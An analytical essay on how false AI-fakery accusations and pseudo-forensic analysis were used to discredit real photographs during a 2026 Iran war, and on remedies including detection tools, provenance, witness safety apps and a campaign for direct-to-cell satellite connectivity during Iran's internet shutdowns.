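After the United States and Israel began bombing Iran on February 28, 2026, people started using forensic analysis methods to discredit real pictures. *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* (anlen and Alimardani, 2026) examines two cases.

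The first concerned photographs of victims of a strike on Niloofar Square in Tehran on March 1. The photographer, Erfan Kouchari, worked for a state-affiliated news agency. An X user who claimed to be a visual effects artist said the photographs were very likely AI-generated, and posted coloured "heatmaps" of them along with answers from the chatbots Gemini and ChatGPT. In real image forensics, a heatmap marks irregular-looking areas of a picture. Nikos Sarris, a researcher who reviewed these heatmaps, said they did not pick out any meaningful features. İlke Demir, who runs a company that traces the origins of content, thought the heatmaps themselves were AI-generated and pointed to a legend that read "Low / High / Map".

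A second photographer, Hamid Vakili, photographed the same scene seconds later from another position. Both men's pictures came through the same wire service, so the confirmation was not fully independent, but faking the scene would have required two consistent sets of images from different angles. Kouchari also posted his originals beside the edited versions. He predicted that this would not convince his accusers, and later deleted the post.

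The other case involved a New York Times photograph of crowds in Tehran after the announcement that Mojtaba Khamenei would be the new Supreme Leader. An X account called the Empirical Research and Forecasting Institute said the picture was fabricated. It used error level analysis, a real technique that looks for differences in compression across an image. But it analysed a screenshot of an Instagram post, including the app's buttons, and taking a screenshot adds further compression effects. The account also published a "normal map", which is used for lighting 3D graphics and cannot detect AI. The journalist Craig Silverman calls this kind of analysis "forensic cosplay".

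The thread had more than 600,000 views. The article argues that the thread reached far more people than any correction would. This is likely, but the article gives no audience figure for the newspaper's reply.

It also suggests that this may be remembered as the first war in which AI overwhelmed the information environment. Brookings, a Washington think tank, found partial support for this in Community Notes, which X users write to add context to each other's posts. More than 5,000 notes had mentioned AI-generated content since the war began, and such notes made up 7 to 8 percent of the total over two months, compared with 1.5 percent around the 2024 US election. More than nine in ten notes were still about something else. Some of the notes about AI were probably false accusations, so the figure doesn't measure how many fakes there were.

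### Eight prisoners and a collage

On April 21, 2026, President Trump shared a collage of eight Iranian women and asked Iran to release them. The collage came from Eyal Yakoby, a pro-Israel activist, who said Iran was about to hang them. Iran's judiciary called this fake news and said that some of the women were already free and the others faced prison at most. The next day, Trump announced that Iran had called off the executions at his request.

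Many people online thought AI had invented the women. Alimardani (2026), in *The Real Iranian Women Protesters Trump Made Look Synthetic*, argued that they had confused AI enhancement, which alters a photograph of a real person, with AI generation, which produces a person who never existed. The women were real, but the collage had the black backgrounds and smoothed skin typical of enhancement.

She then reviewed their cases using the work of human rights groups. Only Bita Hemmati had a confirmed death sentence. Mahboubeh Shabani, whom the authorities accused of carrying wounded protesters on her motorcycle, faced a charge punishable by death. Two others were 15 and 16 when they were arrested. Two women were out on bail, one had disappeared during the protests, and there had been no news of the last since her arrest. Trump's claim of eight imminent executions was therefore wrong, and so was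 the judiciary's claim that nobody faced more than prison.

The article says that all eight names belong to documented political prisoners, but later says that "six of the eight women are real". The first statement is better supported, because the article gives details of all eight cases and cites the group Iran Human Rights for the two with the least information.

The Iranian embassy in South Africa exploited the confusion by posting a grid of eight AI-generated women, announcing that Iran would execute them too, and thanking ChatGPT. Alimardani saw this as mockery that worked only because much of the audience could not, or would not, tell an enhanced photograph from a fabricated one.

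She also argued that people who can't tell real material from fake stop trying and withdraw. Her evidence is one reply to a post by Yakoby, from someone who had come to "question everything". The reply illustrates the idea well but can't show how common the reaction is.

### The graves at Minab

In January, Alimardani wrote that the Iranian government gained most from the liar's dividend. During the war, some of the government's opponents used it too. On February 28, US strikes hit an elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Iranian authorities reported about 170 deaths, including at least 110 schoolchildren. When Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small graves, some opposition accounts in the diaspora called it AI-generated. Later checks confirmed it was real.

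Alimardani wrote about the case in *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (2026) with Afsaneh Rigot, who founded De|Center and had also worked at ARTICLE 19. They argued that accusations of fakery have "no fixed political target". Iran's long record of lying made its evidence easy to reject even when it was true, and bereaved families suffered as a result.

They found the same pattern in Gaza, where Saeed Ismail, a young displaced man, was raising money online for food. Users of the social network Bluesky decided he was AI-generated because the English embroidered on his blanket was garbled, but this was a misprint of a kind common on mass-produced textiles.

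The article's main claim is that a fake only has to create a short period of doubt, even if checking later exposes it. This fits the Minab and Niloofar Square cases, where the accusations spread before anyone could answer them. But the examples don't show how long the doubt lasted or how many people changed their minds. Many accusers already distrusted the Iranian government and might have rejected its photographs without any mention of AI.

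### Remedies and their limits

Alimardani and her colleagues don't think any single measure would solve the problem. They propose several that would work together, beginning with better detection.

In April 2025, WITNESS published *TRIED*, a checklist for detection tools (anlen and Wojciak, 2025). *TRIED* asks developers to test their tools on the compressed, noisy files that people share and to explain results in terms a journalist can use. It also calls for cheaper tools that work in more languages. Such tools would help with blurry footage, but they wouldn't settle a case like Borhan Street, where experts disagreed. Alimardani and Gregory accepted that detection is flawed but still thought it necessary, because a suspicious file often comes with no information about its origin.

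Witnesses first need to be able to record safely. In January, contacts in Iran sent WITNESS photographs of blood on a pavement in Shiraz that showed only the ground, because it was too dangerous to raise a phone higher. Guards at checkpoints searched phones and detained people who had protest footage. Alimardani and Rigot recommend apps such as Proofmode and Tella, which let witnesses encrypt their recordings and control the identifying data attached to them. They also recommend messaging apps that can work from device to device during a shutdown, and archives with copies in several places. These tools protect recordings better than they protect the people who make them. In the article, Alimardani and Rigot acknowledge the danger of searches and call for "harm reduction", but they give little detail on what a witness at a checkpoint should do.

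Provenance is meant to counter accusations of fakery before they are made. A camera or app attaches a record of how it made the file, and editing software adds later changes to that record. An enhanced photograph of a real prisoner could then include evidence that it was made from a real photograph. Few cameras, agencies and platforms support this consistently, and platforms often strip the record when someone uploads a file. Alimardani proposes building provenance into cameras and editing software by default and making platforms preserve it. With anlen, she suggested that photo agencies could start by requiring basic credentials.

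Credentials showing that a camera took his pictures might have helped Kouchari, but probably not much. He had already shown the originals, and credentials can't make people trust a photographer. Many of his critics distrusted him because he worked for a state-affiliated agency.

Provenance records could also put people in danger. If a record names whoever made a file, a government can use it to find dissidents and satirists. Alimardani and Gregory therefore argued that provenance should describe how AI and people each contributed to a file, without identifying the people. This is a sensible rule for a country like Iran, but the time and place of a recording can also give someone away, so witnesses need control over those details too.

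The remaining proposals target technology companies. anlen and Alimardani blamed the crisis partly on companies that released powerful generative tools "without adequate safeguards", after years of warnings from researchers and civil society. They didn't specify which safeguards would have been adequate. Limits on image generators might have reduced the number of fake war videos, but they wouldn't have prevented the attack on the New York Times photograph, because that attack relied on older tools, used badly.

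Alimardani also wants platforms to label AI content consistently and pay for fact-checking during crises. In March 2026, X said it would suspend people from its revenue-sharing programme if they posted AI-generated videos of armed conflict without disclosing it. She noted that X had published no figures on enforcement. Brookings found the policy also weak because it relies on metadata that users can remove and on Community Notes that rarely become visible.

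## Why did Alimardani campaign for satellite connections to ordinary phones?

For most of the first five months of 2026, Iranians who recorded a killing had no way to send the recording out of the country, even if they had made it safely, encrypted the file and attached its provenance.

The first shutdown began at about 8 p.m. on January 8, according to Cloudflare (2026), an internet company that measures traffic on its own network. Traffic stayed near zero until January 21, when it came back for about a day. It returned briefly on January 25 and recovered more fully from January 27. As in 2019, the authorities needed each internet provider to carry out the order. Alimardani told On the Media that the head of one large provider took two hours longer than the others to comply and lost his job for it.

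The second shutdown began on the morning of February 28, as the United States and Israel started bombing. Traffic fell to well under 1 percent of its previous level and did not begin to recover until May 26. The monitoring group NetBlocks counted 2,093 hours of near-total isolation, according to UPI's *Iran's Internet restored for some after 88 days of blackout*. Together, the two shutdowns covered about 108 of the year's first 146 days. Traffic on May 26 peaked at only 40 percent of the year's maximum, and nearly 92 percent of web requests came from Tehran. On June 5, ACLED's *Has Iran really restored internet access?* (2026) reported that connections were still extremely slow and many platforms were restricted.

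Some people stayed online throughout the shutdown. Iranian networks kept announcing most of their addresses to the rest of the internet, which suggested to Cloudflare that the authorities were filtering traffic or letting only approved connections through. A shutdown of that kind lets the authorities grant access as a favour. In *Iran Wields Wartime Internet Access as a Political Tool*, Alimardani (2026) described the wartime arrangement as a trade in which the government granted access to people who would amplify its message.

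### What Starlink could and couldn't do

Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, bypasses Iranian internet providers. The user sets up a dish, called a terminal, that exchanges signals with low-orbit satellites and shares the connection with nearby phones over Wi-Fi. Alimardani told On the Media that Starlink was the only way documentation got out during the January blackout. Without it, she said, the world would have heard only the government's account.

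Very few Iranians had Starlink. Holly Dagres, in the Washington Institute's *Iran’s Next Internet Blackout Is Inevitable*, put the number of users at 50,000 or more, about one Iranian in 1,800. A terminal cost over $1,000 on the black market, according to heise online's *Iran internet shutdown*, and had to be smuggled in. After the January killings, the Trump administration smuggled in more than 6,000, but Reuters reporter David Jeans found that Iranian authorities confiscated terminals during the war and set up jammers across major cities. Prosecutors charged users with spying for the United States and Israel. At least one owner appears to have been beaten and killed.

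It is less clear how easily the authorities can find a terminal. Drones can spot dishes on roofs. In *Iran's internet shutdown* (Mirmohammadsadeghi, 2026), the engineer Mohammad Samizadeh Niko explains that terminals also emit fairly strong microwaves, but in a narrow beam that is difficult to trace. Iran told the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, that it had no equipment able to locate every unauthorised terminal in the country. It had a motive to say so, because it wanted other governments to switch the terminals off. But if the claim was true, it would help explain the jamming and house searches.

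The cost and danger also affected what footage the world saw. It was more likely to come from places where somebody could afford a terminal. The campaign Alimardani started argued that this left the communities suffering the worst atrocities unseen.

### How a phone connects to a satellite

In a direct-to-cell (D2C) service, a phone connects to a satellite as it would to a mobile mast on the ground, so users don't need to smuggle or hide a dish. The satellite relays the traffic to a ground station, which can be in another country.

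Ordinary phones are hard to connect to satellites because they have weak transmitters and small antennas that send their signal in every direction. D2C services usually compensate by using lower frequencies. Each satellite is in view for only a short time, so it must hand the connection over to the next one. The satellite's speed also shifts the signal's frequency, and the equipment has to correct for this. The user needs a clear view of the sky. In early 2026, these limits mostly confined D2C to text messages and other low-data uses.

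Alimardani and the campaign have emphasised that most phones made since 2020 can use D2C. This is true of the first generation of services, which typically work through a mobile operator in the country they serve. But Alimardani told TechRadar that these services would not be a "viable solution in Iran", where the state controls the operators (*Iran’s internet shutdown proves we need to go beyond Starlink and VPNs*, 2026). She was counting on a second generation that could work without local operators.

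That second generation may need newer phones. Saremifar and Ahmadian (2026), in *Direct-to-cell offers Iranians future hope, not a fix today*, explain that satellites using their own frequencies require handsets with suitable chips and antennas. A foreign company such as T-Mobile could bypass Iran's operators by treating Iran as an area without coverage and serving phones there that carry its SIM card or eSIM (a SIM installed as software), but this too would depend on compatible handsets. So the phones Iranians already own are best suited to the kind of service that Iran can block, and the campaign's launch statement doesn't address this problem.

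The law is a separate obstacle. An American company needs authorisation from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to transmit mobile signals into Iran, and the Treasury must confirm that the service complies with sanctions. Nariman Gharib, an activist and cybersecurity expert, points out that the FCC can issue temporary or emergency licences, so any delay would be a matter of political will in Washington.

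Iran would certainly object. In October 2023 an ITU board asked the United States and Norway, which share responsibility for Starlink's registration, to disable terminals in Iran immediately, according to de Selding's *International regulators ask US, Norway to 'immediately disable' Starlink service in Iran*. The United States told the board that it was exceeding its mandate, and in November 2025 added that it had met its obligations, as ASL19 reported. Iran was still complaining about the terminals in January 2026. The ITU has therefore been unable to stop Starlink while Washington is willing to defend it, and could not protect the service if Washington wanted to end it.

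### The Direct2Cell coalition

The campaign began on January 23, 2026, during the first blackout. WITNESS, the digital-rights group Access Now, the Center for Human Rights in Iran, and ARTICLE 19, Alimardani's former employer, signed the launch statement, WITNESS's *Civil society coalition launches campaign calling for Direct-to-Cell satellite connectivity*. A Washington Institute profile credits Alimardani with founding the coalition, but the statement names no founder, and TechRadar describes a joint initiative of Access Now and WITNESS. All three accounts could be true if she brought the organisations together, and she told On the Media that she had been pursuing the idea with other human rights groups since the shutdown began.

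The coalition made five demands:

- Governments should provide the sanctions exemptions, licences and radio spectrum that satellite services need to operate in authoritarian countries, including during shutdowns.
- Satellite companies and regulators should plan coverage, capacity and rapid activation for crisis zones as well as for profitable markets.
- The service should be affordable, easy to activate and usable on common devices, with subsidies or pooled funds to help pay for it.
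- Policymakers and companies should agree on a fast procedure for switching the service on in a documented crisis.
- Development agencies, humanitarian organisations and companies should invest in a model that can last.

The campaign's website, Direct2Cell's *Direct-to-Cell Satellite Internet* (2026), argues that this is urgent because companies are designing their networks now and won't add humanitarian uses later. It warns that they will otherwise build D2C for "Colorado hiking emergencies". The argument is stronger for spectrum rules and phone chips, which are hard to change once they are settled, than for coverage, since Starlink's satellites already serve terminals in Iran.

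Within a week of the war's start, Pentagon officials were discussing a D2C service for Iranians with SpaceX, according to Jeans. SpaceX proposed charging as much as $500 million to launch it and $100 million a month to run it, or up to $1.7 billion in the first year. The price alarmed defence officials, and Jeans could not determine whether the two sides had reached an agreement. A Pentagon spokesman called the Reuters report "wrong", according to the Latin Times, but the report was mainly about what SpaceX charged for military drones, so it is unclear whether he was also denying the D2C proposal.

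A Pentagon-funded service could have connected the people Alimardani wanted to reach. It would also have made it easier to charge users with espionage, because the American military really would have been funding their connections.

The coalition's members continued to argue for D2C on humanitarian grounds. On the twelfth day of the war, Access Now repeated the call with WITNESS and other groups in *Connect the population* (2026), which also described the American and Israeli attacks as unlawful. In Congress, members of both parties introduced bills that would require the administration to develop a strategy including satellite-to-phone technology, according to Freedom House. The FREEDOM Act would provide for an assessment of D2C and ways to counter jamming, according to the Washington Examiner's *Iran's internet is back, until it isn't*. D2C would still need to be licensed after any strategy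 or assessment. Dagres thought the infrastructure could be in place by 2027 but would take years to reach large numbers of people, and she expected China and Iran to lobby for states to keep the power to switch the service off.

### Would it work in Tehran?

Saremifar and Ahmadian, writing for Iran International in June 2026, supported the long-term goal but thought many Iranians expected too much of the technology. The first of the three problems they raised was capacity. A D2C satellite divides its coverage into areas called beams, and everyone in a beam shares its bandwidth, which they put at 4 to 17 megabits per second at present. If 1 percent of Tehran's residents each used a very basic connection of 1 megabit per second, they would need about 99,000 megabits per second in total. Even if a future beam reached 150 megabits per second, which is an optimistic estimate, it would supply less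 than one six-hundredth of that.

This rules out D2C as a replacement for a city's internet, but it is a much weaker objection to using D2C to document abuses. At 10 megabits per second, a beam could in theory carry about 450 video clips of 10 megabytes each in an hour. The real number would be lower because phones transmit weakly and other people would share the beam, but even a small fraction of that would have mattered in January. The campaign is open to the criticism because it promises more than this, including medical consultations and a lifeline on "every mobile phone".

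The second problem is interference. A satellite's signal is so faint when it reaches a phone that a nearby Iranian mast can overpower it, so the authorities could disrupt D2C with equipment they already have. Samizadeh Niko agreed that D2C is easier to jam than a Starlink terminal. He estimated that a powerful jammer could block it for several kilometres in a city, but thought blocking it nationwide would be far harder.

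The third is identification. Every phone has a unique hardware number, which Iran's registration system, Hamta, can link to a SIM card and often to a named person. Saremifar and Ahmadian warned that a registered phone connecting through a foreign operator could stand out, but they didn't explain how Iranian authorities would see the connection if it went straight to a satellite. A more obvious danger is that an officer searching a phone at a checkpoint might find a foreign eSIM. Samizadeh Niko thought D2C users would be much harder to locate by their radio signals than people with terminals, though the satellite company would still know roughly where they were.

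### Who controls the switch?

That knowledge is one reason to worry about depending on a private company. Another is that the company can turn the service off. Musk ordered Starlink switched off in parts of Ukraine during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in 2022, according to earlier Reuters reporting that Jeans cites. The Space Review observed that Starlink had ended the Iranian state's monopoly over connectivity, but that control over information now also depended on who owned the networks.

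Alimardani acknowledged the problem when On the Media asked her about Starlink. She cited an essay by a Sudanese activist who argued that people in Sudan did not have the luxury of hating Elon Musk, because civilians needed his service during the civil war. She proposed avoiding reliance on one company and getting "concrete commitments" from satellite operators to turn on their services in the most dangerous situations.

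The first part will be difficult. The campaign lists several other companies with relevant technology, including AST SpaceMobile, Apple, Amazon and Eutelsat, but SpaceX owns more than 60 percent of all satellites in orbit. SpaceX has also been moving towards selling mobile service directly to consumers, and held talks about a partnership with the American internet provider Charter, as Fortune (2026) reported in June.

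The second part is more promising, since a commitment made in advance would be harder to abandon than a favour granted during a crisis. But the coalition's demands don't say who would decide that a shutdown qualified, or what would happen to a company that broke its commitment. American operators would also remain subject to the FCC and the Treasury, whatever they had promised.

A new reason for switching off satellite service emerged in November 2026, when the Washington Post reported that Iranian forces had used Starlink early in the war for command and control and to oversee attack drones. Musk was reportedly "enraged" when he found out (Paoletto, 2026, *Iran Used Elon Musk’s Starlink to Attack US Forces*). SpaceX could deactivate the terminals in Iran, but dissidents and ordinary Iranians also depend on them (Ma, 2026, *Iran used SpaceX's Starlink to command its forces and oversee drone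 attacks*). D2C would pose the same dilemma with millions of phones. The coalition's five demands cover how to turn a service on quickly, but include no rule for when an operator may turn it off.
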